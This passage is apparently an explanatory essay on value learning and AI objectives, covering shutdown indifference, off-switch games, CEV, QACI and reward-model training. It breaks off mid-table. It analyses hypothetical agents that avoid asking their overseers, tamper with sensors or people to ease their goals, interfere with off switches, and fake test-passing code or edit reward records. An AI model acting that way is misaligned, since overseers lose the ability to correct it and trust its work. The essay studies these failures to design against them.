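A robot that learns from people has to know how reliably they act on their values. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue that it can't learn this from their behaviour. They treat a person's policy as the product of two things, a reward function R that represents what the person wants and a planner p that turns wants into actions:

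π = p(R)

An observer sees only π, and many pairs of p and R produce the same π. Suppose a patient refuses an injection every time a nurse offers it.

| What the patient wants | How the patient chooses | What a machine serving that goal would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To avoid the injection | Picks the best option | Withhold it |
| To have the injection | Picks the worst option | Give it |

Both explanations predict every refusal. A milder version of the second is common, though the second itself may look absurd. The patient may want the benefits of the injection but refuse it out of a fear of needles. Whether the machine should respect the refusal or help the patient overcome the fear depends on how much of the refusal reflects the patient's goals and how much is a failure to pursue them.

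A preference for simple explanations works for predictions in AIXI, but it doesn't identify the right planner p and reward R. It doesn't rule out the absurd explanation, because reversing both the goal and the planner takes only a few extra bits. It doesn't favour the realistic explanation either. Anyone who knows p and R can compute π, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of π. A trivial pair comes within a few bits of that minimum. It combines a perfectly rational planner with a reward of +1 for whatever the person actually does, the same trick that turns an arbitrary table of actions into a utility function. A realistic account has to separate the person's goals from their biases, which usually takes more bits.

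A value learner that adopted the trivial pair would conclude that people never make mistakes. It would treat the patient's fear of needles as one of the patient's values and might protect that fear.

Value learning is still possible despite this argument. People routinely infer one another's wishes by assuming, for example, that someone who winces is in pain and would rather not be. Designers could build similar assumptions into a system, but behaviour alone can't show whether they are right, because the rival explanations predict the same behaviour.

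Labelled examples are more direct evidence, but they also leave gaps. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines training data in which people rate real cases of human happiness highly and real cases of suffering poorly. The simplest generalisation may be that human-shaped things that claim to be happy are valuable, which would include animatronic dolls, since nothing in the data distinguishes them from people. A safe learner would notice this ambiguity and ask the programmers about it. However, Soares points out that it might first spend a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and that the programmers might lose interest before it asked whether brains are necessary.

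### Avoiding the answer, or steering it

An agent that can ask questions can also decide not to, and its present values can influence which values it will learn. Armstrong calls this influence motivated value selection. In his example, an agent considers two utility functions equally likely to be correct, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which utility function is right before it acts.

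If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 by its mixed values. If it asks, it expects to hear "cake" or "death" with equal probability and to act accordingly. Asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 when the agent judges each result by the values it will have after hearing the answer. But if it judges the results by its present mixed values, the cake is worth 0.5 and the deaths 1.5, for an average of 1, so it avoids asking. Armstrong calls this the naive version of the problem and warns that designers can easily introduce it by accidentally writing P(U is right | evidence, action) instead of P(U is right | w).

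Soares describes a similar failure in a machine that rates outcomes by what it has learned so far. Suppose it rates a world full of happy-looking animatronics highly, and predicts that further training would lower this rating. It would then favor removing its own learning framework, because that leads to more animatronics.

Using the correct formula isn't enough. Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking is now worth 1 and staying silent is still worth 1.5, so the agent stays silent and causes three deaths. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3 and it would try very hard to get its answer.

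This agent knows what it would learn but hasn't changed its beliefs to match. An ordinary Bayesian can't do that with facts, because the average of its possible future probabilities must equal its present one. Armstrong requires the same for values:

E[P(U is right | a)] = P(U is right), for every U and every action a

He calls this conservation of expected ethics. An agent that expects to hear "cake" must already believe that cake is right, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

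Even this condition leaves a loophole. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, and will find out which is which before it acts. If it doesn't ask, it makes three of whichever is easy, for an expected utility of 1.5. But suppose the programmers would answer, "The right one is the hard one." The agent would then make one of the hard thing, for a utility of 1, so it prefers not to ask. The condition holds, because on average the answer leaves cake and death equally likely to be right. To close the loophole, Armstrong requires the equation to hold given any fact h as well:

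E[P(U is right | h, a)] = P(U is right | h)

He doesn't know how to build an agent that satisfies this, and suspects that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

The agent could also change the evidence instead of avoiding it. Everitt and Hutter show that an inverse reinforcement learner may want to alter its sensory input so that the evidence favours a utility function that is easier to satisfy. In their alternative, value reinforcement learning, rewards are evidence about the right U. The agent may take an action only if two predictions of the resulting reward agree, one based on its model of its sensors and the other on its current beliefs about U. If the agent jams the sensor at 3, the first prediction is 3, but the second is usually different, so the rule excludes the action. Designers therefore don't have to list the forbidden kinds of tampering.

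People are harder to protect from tampering than sensors are. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing a design by imagining a button that rewrites human brains and asking whether pressing it would raise the machine's expected utility. The essay proposes that the machine predict its own value updates using a deliberately false model, in which its actions can't influence the people who supply those updates. It calls this a "weird doublethink" but compares it to how people reason about moral questions.

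An agent with a settled utility function might still change it for strategic reasons. Hibbard's proof that his agent would keep its utility function assumes that nothing in the environment can read the agent's program. In 2020, James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström argued that an agent whose utility function others can partly observe might alter it to bargain better, make credible promises and threats, or resist blackmail.

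For example, suppose a rival threatens to destroy 10 units of what a machine values unless it gives up 4. A machine that maximizes only the total will give them up. If it first rewrites its utility function so that giving in to a threat lowers its utility by 100, it will refuse, and a rival that can read the new function has no reason to make the threat. The machine is then 4 units better off by its original utility function. The example depends on the rival being able to verify the change. A machine could therefore abandon a well-chosen or well-learned goal because other agents can read its utility function.

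### Paying the agent not to mind

Armstrong's other approach is utility indifference, which compensates the agent for a change so exactly that it has no reason to prevent or cause it. He first developed it for an off button. The shutdown signal passes through a random event that almost always lets it through (X) and very rarely blocks it (¬X). The designer then gives each world where the signal gets through the utility of the matching world where it doesn't:

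U′(w with X) = U(w with ¬X)

U′(w with ¬X) = U(w with ¬X)

If staying on is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 0, an ordinary agent would give up almost 10 to disable the button. An agent maximizing U′ expects 10 either way, so it would give up nothing. It acts as if the signal could never get through, although its beliefs about the button are accurate.

For a change of goal from u to v, Armstrong adjusts the new utility function at the moment of the change:

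u → v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u)

u→v means that the signal for the change gets through, and u→u means that the random event blocks it permanently. The formula subtracts what the agent expects to achieve under its new goal and adds what it would have expected under its old one. If the agent expects 10 by keeping u, its adjusted total is 10 whether it expects 3 under v (3 − 3 + 10) or 20 (20 − 20 + 10). The two adjustments are constants, so they don't affect the agent's decisions after the change. Armstrong proves that the agent acts purely on u before the change and purely on v after it.

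The term to subtract has to be the expected value of the new goal. *Proper value learning through indifference*, an online post, describes an earlier formula that subtracted the expected value of the old goal. With that formula, if the new goal always gave 10 less than the old one, the agent would lose 10 from the change and would resist it. If the new goal gave 10 more, the agent would sacrifice up to 10 to cause the change.

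Indifference has several known defects.

- The agent has no reason to keep the button working. It might dismantle the button for raw materials, or build other agents that have no button.
- It will sacrifice any amount of what it will value later for a tiny gain now. A machine that is about to switch from cutting queues to curing patients would sell next year's drugs to shorten this week's queue.
- The formula requires bounded utilities, or at least an agent that can produce only a bounded amount of utility.
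- The agent has no desire to learn better values. Adding one upsets the balance, although Armstrong thinks that designers could calculate the effect precisely.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) traces part of the first defect to how researchers model the agent. An earlier analysis by Soares, Armstrong and others found that this kind of agent had no incentive to preserve its shutdown behaviour. In that analysis, the utility function is outside the simulated universe, where nothing can damage it, so even a superintelligent agent would use no resources to protect it. The 2019 paper therefore puts the function inside the universe, as it would be in a physical machine, so that the agent has a reason to protect it.

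### Objectives that accept correction

Christiano's approval-directed agent avoids pursuing outcomes directly. It estimates how highly an overseer would rate each action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating:

a = argmax over a of E[overseer's rating of a]

The agent doesn't disable an off switch if the overseer would rate that action poorly, whatever the action would achieve. However, the agent is limited by what the overseer can recognise as good. In Christiano's chess example, the agent plays the moves its overseer approves of instead of the best moves.

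In 2025, Elliott Thornley proposed training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. The proposal relies on incomplete preferences, which he defends against the money pump argument. Suppose a medical machine would cure 2 patients in one week or 6 in two weeks, and has a 50% chance of being shut down after the first week. It could cut that chance to 10% by giving up one cure.

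| Choice | Cures if it runs one week | Cures if it runs two weeks | Expected cures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the switch alone | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Interfere with the switch | 1 | 5 | 4.6 |

A machine that maximises expected cures interferes with its off switch. Thornley's agent compares only histories of the same length, whether one week or two. Interfering is worse at both lengths, so the agent leaves the switch alone. The same comparison would stop it from giving up a cure to repair a broken switch, so somebody else has to maintain the switch.

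Aran Nayebi's proposal, also from 2025, makes it part of the objective to keep the off switch usable. He replaces the single utility function with five, in order of priority: deferring to humans, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing the assigned task. The five are weighted far enough apart that a lower-ranked utility can't outweigh a higher one.

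In an off-switch game where a good action is worth +1 and a bad one −2, a robot that is 99% confident its action is good gains about 0.18 in expected utility by bypassing a human who is right 80% of the time. This gain can never exceed 1, however confident the robot is and however unreliable the human, so a bonus of more than 1 for waiting is always enough to make the robot defer. Human error will still block some good actions, but the robot's deference no longer depends on its prior being right.

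Nayebi proves that his agent defers in a version of the game where it can't observe everything. He also proves an upper bound on the probability of a violation over many steps when the agent has learned each of the five utilities with a small error. But he shows that no general procedure can decide whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever violate these properties.

The ranking also requires a definition of deference. A machine could leave the switch untouched and persuade everyone that they would never want to use it. A definition that permits this would rate the machine as fully deferential, but if the definition prohibits all influence on people's decisions, the machine could answer almost no questions. Somebody has to specify which kinds of influence are acceptable, and the weights make that specification more important than the task.

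## Attempts to write a complete objective

A few people have tried to write a complete objective for a superintelligence, leaving nothing for a designer to fill in later. None of their formulas could run on a real computer. The formulas specify what the machine should aim at, so that others can look for faults before anyone works on an approximation.

### Human history as a long computation

A contributor to the online forum LessWrong made one of the shortest proposals after hearing Nick Bostrom speak at Berkeley. The post, *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, concerns a "supercontroller", a machine that is extremely good at maximising whatever function its designers choose. The function is

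f(u) = D(u/h) / D(u)

Here u is a description of the universe, h is a description of human history so far, and D is logical depth, a measure introduced by C. H. Bennett. An object's logical depth is roughly the time a universal computer needs to produce it from its compressed description. It differs from Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the program's length rather than its running time. A string of a million ones is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because a program that contains the tosses only has to copy them out. The answers to a long list of hard logic puzzles are deep, because a short program can produce them, but only by working through every puzzle. D(u/h) is the time needed to produce u when the computer already has h.

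The proposer wants to prevent the end of human history, which they see as a computation whose results a paperclip maximiser would erase. But the ratio gives the highest scores to universes that humanity did nothing to shape. Having the history h can only help in computing the universe u, so the ratio can't rise much above 1, and it reaches 1 when h is no help.

Suppose, for example, that human history took 40 units of computing time and that two possible futures each have a depth of 100. In the first, people carry on, so a computer that starts from h needs only 60 more units. In the second, alien crystals have covered the Earth and h is useless, so the computer still needs all 100 units.

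| Objective | People carry on | Crystals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D(u/h) / D(u) | 0.6 | 1 |
| (D(h) + D(u/h)) / D(u) | 1 | 1.4 |
| D(u) − D(u/h) | 40 | 0 |

The proposer noticed during the discussion that the formula was wrong and tried the one in the second row, which has the same fault. A follow-up post, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, replaced it with the difference in the third row, which ranks the two futures as intended.

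One commenter compared the new formula with entropy, which depends far more on temperature and mixing than on objects and people. The commenter expected the objective to be "dominated by some irrelevant micro-scale property like temperature". The proposer replied that h records the large-scale features of human life, so a universe that is easy to compute from h should keep them.

Other commenters pointed out that a universe can be easy to compute from h without preserving anything interesting about h. The machine could repeatedly run h through a scrambling function and fill the universe with the output. The proposer wasn't convinced, but the example above supports the critics. Sixty units of scrambling give a depth of 100. For a computer that already has h, the depth is 60, so the score is 40, the same as for a future full of people.

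The proposer accepts as a rough rule that D(u) − D(u/h) can't exceed D(h), which is 40 here. A universe that contains a record of h and nothing else of any depth also scores about 40 − 0 = 40, so the machine could reach the maximum by storing the record and stopping.

Another commenter asked why anyone who could specify h wouldn't simply program the machine to keep h in existence. The proposer answered that it is easier to describe everything that might matter about humanity than to pick out what is essential. That is probably true, but the description then includes wars and diseases, and the formula has no term that separates them from the rest.

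### Ratings from a model of humanity

Hibbard's agent, which scores the hidden states of a learned model, still needs a function that assigns the scores. In his 2015 book, Hibbard bases this function on human values, which he thinks people can't write down as rules. He cites experiments in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Many of the men explained why they had chosen the face they had actually rejected. He also points out that translation software that learned statistically from large samples of real text did better than software based on linguists' rules, and he expects statistical learning to work better for values too.

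Learning human values takes a powerful machine, and a powerful machine is dangerous until it has learned them. Hibbard therefore splits the work into two stages. In the first, each person talks to a separate simple agent, and none of these agents sees enough to form a model of society. A central system watches all the conversations and learns a model of the world, but takes no actions apart from reporting the model. In the second stage, another agent acts in the world and scores each possible future z by

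u(z) = average over people d of f(the rating that d, as d is now, would give to z)

The ratings run from 0 to 1. The people in the model give them, because real people couldn't rate so many futures. Each modelled person explores a simulation of a short stretch of the future, with sights and sounds, and then rates it.

The words "as d is now" prevent the machine from changing people to make them easier to please. Suppose one plan improves medicine, and both present and future people would rate the result 0.8. Another plan operates on everyone's brain so that they rate everything 1. If the machine used future people's ratings, it would choose the surgery. It uses present people's ratings instead, and they might rate that future 0.1 if they visited it, so the machine chooses medicine. Hibbard's first proposal, in 2001, lacked this protection. It rewarded the machine for signs of happiness in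 faces and voices, and he now thinks this might lead the machine to alter people so that they show more of those signs.

The function f gives extra weight to people with low ratings. Hibbard considered maximising the lowest rating, following the philosopher John Rawls, but one inconsolable person could then make every plan score equally badly. As a compromise, he allows any f that rises more and more slowly as the rating increases. This two-person example uses f(x) = log₂(1 + x).

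| What the machine maximises | Ratings of 0.9 and 0.1 | Ratings of 0.48 and 0.48 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average rating | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Lowest rating | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Average of f | 0.53 | 0.57 |

Anyone the model predicts will be dead when the ratings are collected counts as 0. If the machine left them out of the average instead, it could raise the average by killing people who were hard to satisfy. The machine also has to relearn people's values periodically, because Hibbard thinks a world run forever by today's values would be a catastrophe. He suggests that the current members of the group decide by consensus who else counts as human.

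The design assumes that a brief visit reveals whether a future is good. Hibbard concedes that people judge a future less accurately by seeing it than by living in it, but expects that people as a whole will give low ratings to catastrophes. That is reasonable for futures chosen at random, but the machine searches for the futures with the highest ratings, and some of those will rate highly because they look better than they are. For example, a society that seems pleasant during a short visit but would be unbearable over a lifetime could get a higher rating than one that is decent throughout.

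Averaging ratings also raises the problem of Ann and Ben's scales again. Hibbard's limits of 0 and 1 are meant to work like "one person, one vote", though he admits that adding up different people's values has no rigorous basis. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises a group of linked ideas that includes maximising people's aggregate preferences, and finds that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. Hibbard also acknowledges the political risks. He notes that slavery survived for most of a century under a democratic constitution, and calls his own design collectivist and intrusive.

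### Coherent extrapolated volition

People's present ratings may rest on ignorance or haste, as when a patient refuses treatment after misreading a leaflet. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should instead follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer and better. "Coherent" means that the machine acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree and holds back where they conflict.

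Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* distinguishes this proposal for a machine from a related theory about ethics. According to the theory, to ask what is right is to ask what would result from extrapolating our present way of making decisions in directions such as "What if I knew more?" Someone could reject the theory and still think a machine should follow people's extrapolated wishes, because that seems safer than following any list of values its designers might write.

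*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) likewise recommends that work on machine ethics draw on ideal preference theories, which base value on what people would want under ideal conditions. But coherent extrapolated volition doesn't specify how to extrapolate a person, how long to continue, or how much agreement is enough, so it isn't a formula. Three later proposals are attempts to make something like it exact.

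### A person with unlimited time to think

The first is the full version of Paul Christiano's virtual human, one of the candidates for Bostrom's value criterion. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, uses Bostrom's term for specifying a goal by describing how to find it. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives the basic idea:

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection

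Christiano's definition replaces "I" and "reflection" with mathematical objects. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains, it first defines a model of a single human brain and then specifies an environment for the model to think in. In outline:

H = the simplest program that fits detailed data about a person's brain

U = the number that H outputs after deliberating in environment E

E gives the simulated person enormous computing power and as much time as they want, which they could use to study ethics, consult copies of themselves or simulate the outside world. U does not take a world w as an input because the person is supposed to work out what the outside machine will do and choose the number accordingly. The machine then acts to make that number as high as it can.

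The machine only has to estimate the result of this computation, which would take absurdly long to run, much as a mathematician can be confident that a conjecture is true without a proof. For example, the machine could be nearly certain that the simulated person wouldn't reward it for killing everyone. Christiano hoped that people could reason about what the process would output, and that a machine at least as clever could therefore do so too.

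This assumes that the simplest program fitting the data is the person. It also assumes that the deliberation goes well, which is harder to defend. A single mind alone with vast power might go mad, or drift until it cared about nothing the original person cared about. It might also ask a simulated copy of the outside machine for help, which would give the machine influence over its own goal. Critics can describe such failures from outside the process, so what people value can't be defined as whatever the process outputs.

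Christiano wrote that his definition was the first precise goal he knew of that wasn't obviously terrible if pursued without restrictions, but that it wasn't an adequate solution to the control problem. He later replaced it, explaining that a powerful machine might be unable to reason about anything so abstract and that the definition relied on imaginary people in circumstances very unlike real life. The newer version relies on predictions about people who live in the real world under the machine's protection and who pass hard decisions on to their later selves. But the machine might predict some of those later selves badly, because they live in worlds so improbable that it never needed to predict them.

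### Changing a question that somebody answered

The question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), devised by Tamsin Leake, starts from a real event instead of a simulated brain. A person receives a question stored as computer data, spends some time on it and stores an answer. The machine's goal depends on what would have happened with a different question:

QACI(q′) = the answer the person would have stored if the question had been q′

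If q′ asks for a utility function, the machine maximises the one in the answer. Answering can also involve sending further questions, so the deliberation can continue well beyond one interval. Orthogonal's *the QACI alignment plan table of contents*, a guide from the research group behind the plan, lists QACI as a way to implement coherent extrapolated volition. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson write the scheme out as mathematics and believe most of the critical details are in place.

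Like any goal about the world, this one requires the machine to find something in its model, in this case a piece of data. Orthogonal argues that "maximise diamonds" would be harder to specify, because a designer would have to define diamonds in a way that still works after changes in physics. A file of a million random bits, by contrast, almost certainly occurs only where somebody put it. The drawback is that the person in the interval gets all the power, so if that person wanted diamonds, the machine would maximise them.

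*a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* describes a "carver" function that finds the data by splitting a possible world into the question and everything else. The function returns a way to put a different question in the same place. A second carving extracts the answer from the altered world. In most other worlds, a given carving would return garbage. The hope is that enough carvings work for their signal to stand out from the noise.

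This hope depends on the failed carvings returning different answers. If carvings with 5% of the total weight work and the others return unrelated nonsense, the right answer still gets more weight than any other. But suppose carvings with another 10% of the weight locate a backup copy of the question that nobody read. Changing the backup would have no effect on the person, so these carvings all return the answer to the original question. That answer outweighs the right one, and the machine gets its goal from the answer to a different question.

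### Working out values from the brain itself

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI tries to define the correct values instead of simulating somebody's search for them. Ku supposes that unlimited computing power is available, along with a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. The utility function is part of a published program that takes these models as inputs. In outline:

U = compromise(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

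where uᵢ stands for the values that person i's own standards support.

*Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* describes a program that interprets each brain as carrying out a decision algorithm, which includes the principles a person uses to decide what to value and how to make decisions. The program then works out what those principles imply. Ku considers this cleaner than Christiano's method, which copies a whole person, including every bias.

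Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour doesn't determine values applies less directly here, because the program also uses information about the brain's inner workings. But the program still needs a rule for choosing among interpretations. Part of Ku's rule is charity, the philosophical principle of preferring the interpretation on which a person makes the most sense. If the rule or the program's built-in theory of ethics is wrong, the program will follow the mistake exactly. Ku suggests checking whether the theory matches what people mean by "ought", and would ideally like a theory that can correct itself.

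A commenter on *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* pointed out a more technical problem with the compromise between people, which is that it depends on how the program divides the world into outcomes. Suppose 13 people rank a clinic, a park and a road, and the compromise is the ranking that reverses the fewest of their preferences between pairs. Five rank them clinic, park, road; four rank them park, road, clinic; and four rank them road, clinic, park.

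| Compromise ranking | Reversals with one road | Reversals with two roads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic, park, road | 16 | 28 |
| Park, road, clinic | 18 | 27 |
| Road, clinic, park | 18 | 32 |

In the last column, the program lists two versions of the road, perhaps with different paint, that everyone considers equally good. The best compromise then ranks the park first instead of the clinic, although nobody's wishes have changed.

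Ku accepted a correction and planned to have each person's utility function cover lotteries as well as outcomes. The initial version takes the division of the world as given, perhaps from the machine's own model. In *25 min talk on MetaEthical.AI with questions from Stuart*, Ku explains that a practical system would use approximations and needn't read anyone's brain directly. The exact definition would specify what to approximate.

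### What each proposal leaves to be found

| Proposal | Specified directly | Deferred | Must be located in the world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical depth | A formula for dependence on human history | Which parts of that history matter | A description of humanity |
| Learned human values | How to collect and combine ratings | The ratings, and later changes in values | Every person, in a learned model |
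| Coherent extrapolated volition | The kind of idealisation, in words | The method of extrapolation and all the values | Humanity |
| Indirect normativity | A brain model and a place to think | Everything the simulated person decides | Data about one brain |
| QACI | A change to one past question | Everything the person answers | Two pieces of data |
| MetaEthical.AI | A theory of minds and ethics | The content of each person's values | Every adult brain and its decision algorithm |

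Indirect normativity and QACI, the two proposals that require the least information about the world, depend on a single person's judgment. Hibbard's and Ku's proposals distribute the power among everyone, but they require a much more detailed model and a rule for settling disagreements.

### Would deliberation converge?

Deliberation can converge in two senses. One person's views might settle, or different people's views might settle in the same place. Suppose x is the weight somebody puts on equality as opposed to liberty, with Ann starting at 0.6 and Ben at 0.4. If each round of reflection moves them halfway towards 0.5, they end up agreeing. But reflection might instead strengthen whichever value a person already favours, say by the rule x → x² / (x² + (1 − x)²). Ann then moves to 0.69, 0.84 and 0.96, eventually settling at 1, while Ben moves to 0.31, 0.16 and 0.04, eventually settling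 at 0.

Kantian philosophers such as Christine Korsgaard argue that consistency alone leads to ethics, so anyone who reasoned well enough would reach the same basic principles. Allan Gibbard replies with a hypothetical Caligula who aims to maximise suffering and has no inconsistency to correct.

Petersen argues that coherence rules out more goals than one might think. He uses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, and would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Bostrom replies that such a person could still be extremely good at getting what he wants. But Sharon Street illustrates what this would involve with a character called Hortense, who books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic, knowing that she will be horrified then and cancel. So she has to plot against her Tuesday self, perhaps by hiring thugs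 to drag her there, even though that self will know every detail of the plan. Petersen concludes that such a goal divides an agent against itself, so an agent that wanted its plans to last would give it up.

Hortense's goal is unstable because her Tuesday self opposes it. Caligula wants the same thing every day, so Street's example gives him no reason to change. Coherence over time may rule out some strange goals, but it doesn't make the remaining ones converge.

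Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, also tries to derive ethics from the nature of agency. He arrives at two moral principles, one resembling a rule about how to treat people and the other a concern for consequences. If the derivation works, it could give people with very different values some common ground. But Smith says that the two principles have to be weighed against each other, and two people who accept both could still weigh them differently.

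Some people may also not want to reflect. If their standing in a group depends on never changing their minds, their extrapolated selves might refuse to reconsider anything. Ku would handle such cases by following only the reasoning that a person's own deeper standards support, while Christiano would let the deliberation run long enough that he expects it to settle. Neither method ensures that different people reach the same conclusions. If they don't, the goal in Christiano's 2012 definition or in QACI depends on whom the designers pick, and coherent extrapolated volition may allow a machine to do very little.

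## Loss and cost functions in systems that are trained

Developers of today's most capable AI systems choose functions that score a neural network's outputs, and a training process adjusts the network's parameters to improve the scores. They don't write down a utility function for the machine to maximise. According to Genewein and colleagues, a developer usually trains a large network to predict human-written text, then fine-tunes it in several stages, partly with reinforcement learning, after which the parameters stay fixed. Over the past year, the later stages have started to use as much computing as the first, or more. A 2026 model is therefore trained on at least two objective functions, and it need not be pursuing any of them.

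### Predicting the next word

The first stage minimises the log-loss. For a text of N tokens it is

loss = −(1/N) Σ log₂ P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens

where P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose only two words can follow "The patient is getting", and in the training text "better" follows three times in four and "worse" once in four.

| Model's probability for "better" | Loss if "better" follows | Loss if "worse" follows | Average loss |
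| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.42 | 2 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.94 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 1.67 |

The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies, for any frequencies and any number of words. Overconfidence raises the loss more than caution does here, because the loss grows without limit as the probability the model gave to the word that came next approaches 0. Even the best model has an average loss of 0.81 bits per word, because the text is partly unpredictable.

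### Log-loss and universal prediction

The log-loss summed over a whole text is the number of bits an ideal compression program would need to store the text using the model's predictions. Genewein and colleagues therefore say that training a huge network to minimize this loss on internet-scale data can be viewed as approximating universal compression with limited resources.

The universal predictor, like AIXI, averages over all programs. Its total loss on a text of any length is at most K(ν) bits higher than that of any program ν.

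Minimising log-loss pushes a network towards predicting as if it weighed hypotheses by Bayes's theorem, although it contains no list of hypotheses and nobody programmed the theorem into it. Suppose half the training documents come from a clinic where 90% of the notes read "better", half come from one where 30% do, and the documents aren't labelled by clinic. For the first note in a document, the best probability for "better" is 0.6. If that note does read "better", Bayes's theorem gives a 75% chance that the document came from the first clinic, so the best probability for the second note is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. Any other pair of probabilities has a higher average loss.

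The weights in this example come from how often each source appears in the data, not from program length. Genewein and colleagues cite work suggesting that the method could in principle reach the universal limit, but note that current models still have trouble with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning.

Even a perfect predictor would have no goal of its own. It would supply the probabilities in the general form, but not U or the argmax. It gives "better" a probability of 0.75 whether or not anyone wants the patient to recover. It can continue a text written by someone with a goal, such as a surgeon's plan or a fraudster's email, but that goal comes from the text and changes with the next prompt.

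A network trained to predict text also differs from Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, which used the delusion box to make its own observations predictable. Training compares the network's probabilities with text that people have already written, so the network can't lower its loss by changing the text. Turning a predictor into an agent also requires planning. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far today's agent software provides that planning, and how far models trained with reinforcement learning make decisions implicitly.

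### Rewarding whole answers

In the reinforcement-learning stage, the network produces complete answers and receives a reward for each. A common objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer and r(x, y) is the answer's reward. The reward may come from an automatic check or from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. π is the model being trained, and E[r] is the average reward of its answers. π_ref is the reference model, usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training.

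The KL term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the new model's answers. It is 0 if both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the new model gives more probability to answers that were unlikely under the reference. β sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty helps keep the text fluent and limits the damage when a learned reward is inaccurate for unusual answers.

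This objective has an exact optimum:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, solve the equation for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

β · E[ln Z(x)] − β · KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is 0 only when π equals π*.

Suppose the reference model gives an accurate answer with probability 0.2 and a vague one with probability 0.8, and their rewards are 1 and 0.

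| β | Probability of the accurate answer at the optimum |
| --- | --- |
| Extremely large | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 |

As β approaches 0, the optimal policy approaches the argmax of the general form. At any higher β, it keeps some randomness and never gives an answer that the reference model would never give. The reward r corresponds to U only in the first term. The penalty depends on the probabilities the policy gives to its answers, so no function of the answers alone can express the whole objective.

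### Rewards from tests and proofs

In programming and mathematics, a computer can often calculate the reward without a human judge or a reward model. The reward might be 1 if a program passes every test, if a final answer matches the known one, or if proof-checking software such as Lean accepts every step of a proof, and 0 otherwise. These checks take little enough computation to run on enormous numbers of attempts. A confident tone doesn't affect the result.

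If rewards are either 0 or 1, then as β approaches 0, the optimum approaches the reference model's distribution restricted to the answers that pass. Suppose the reference model repairs a faulty program correctly 4% of the time, produces a fake that only stores the outputs the tests expect 1% of the time, and fails the tests the other 95% of the time. In the limit, 80% of the answers are correct repairs and 20% are fakes. Training removes the failures but keeps the four-to-one ratio of repairs to fakes, because both get a reward of 1.

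Better tests would catch fake solutions. A proof checker is harder to satisfy this way, because a list of worked examples can't replace a general proof. But it checks only the formal statement it is given, so if somebody mistranslates a theorem into the formal language, a proof of the wrong theorem receives full reward.

### Many goals fit the same training record

People often describe a trained model as if it were trying to minimise its loss or maximise its reward. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call a related belief the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. It holds that training produces a model that does as well on the objective as any function could, across all the situations the model will meet. They write the training problem as

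minimise (score on the training data) + λ · (penalty)

where the penalty favours simple or well-behaved models and λ sets its strength. They then split the shortfall from the best possible function into three errors. With invented figures for the two-word example:

| Model | Real-world loss | Error added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best possible function | 0.81 | |
| Best that this network could represent | 0.83 | Approximation: 0.02 |
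| Best on the finite training data | 0.86 | Estimation: 0.03 |
| What training actually produced | 0.90 | Optimisation: 0.04 |

Maier and colleagues argue that all three errors are above zero in practice, so the assumption is false. That alone proves little about goals, since a model that fell short by a thousandth of a bit would also violate the assumption. The estimation error matters more because far more functions fit a finite set of examples than are correct everywhere, and training may produce any of them. Maier and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learns to recognise insects from natural photographs and then fails on unusual backgrounds because it has associated insects with foliage.

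The training data can also change in response to the model. For example, a recommendation system affects what its users like, and their later behaviour becomes its new training data, so the loss function no longer defines a fixed target.

Even if all three errors were zero, a perfect score would not establish a model's aim, because the score depends only on behaviour and several aims can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a coding model always writes correct programs during training, where the tests are thorough. The table shows what the model would do later under each of four possible goals.

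| Goal | In training | If the tests miss a bug | If it can edit its reward record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solve the user's problem | Correct program | Fixes the bug | Leaves the record alone |
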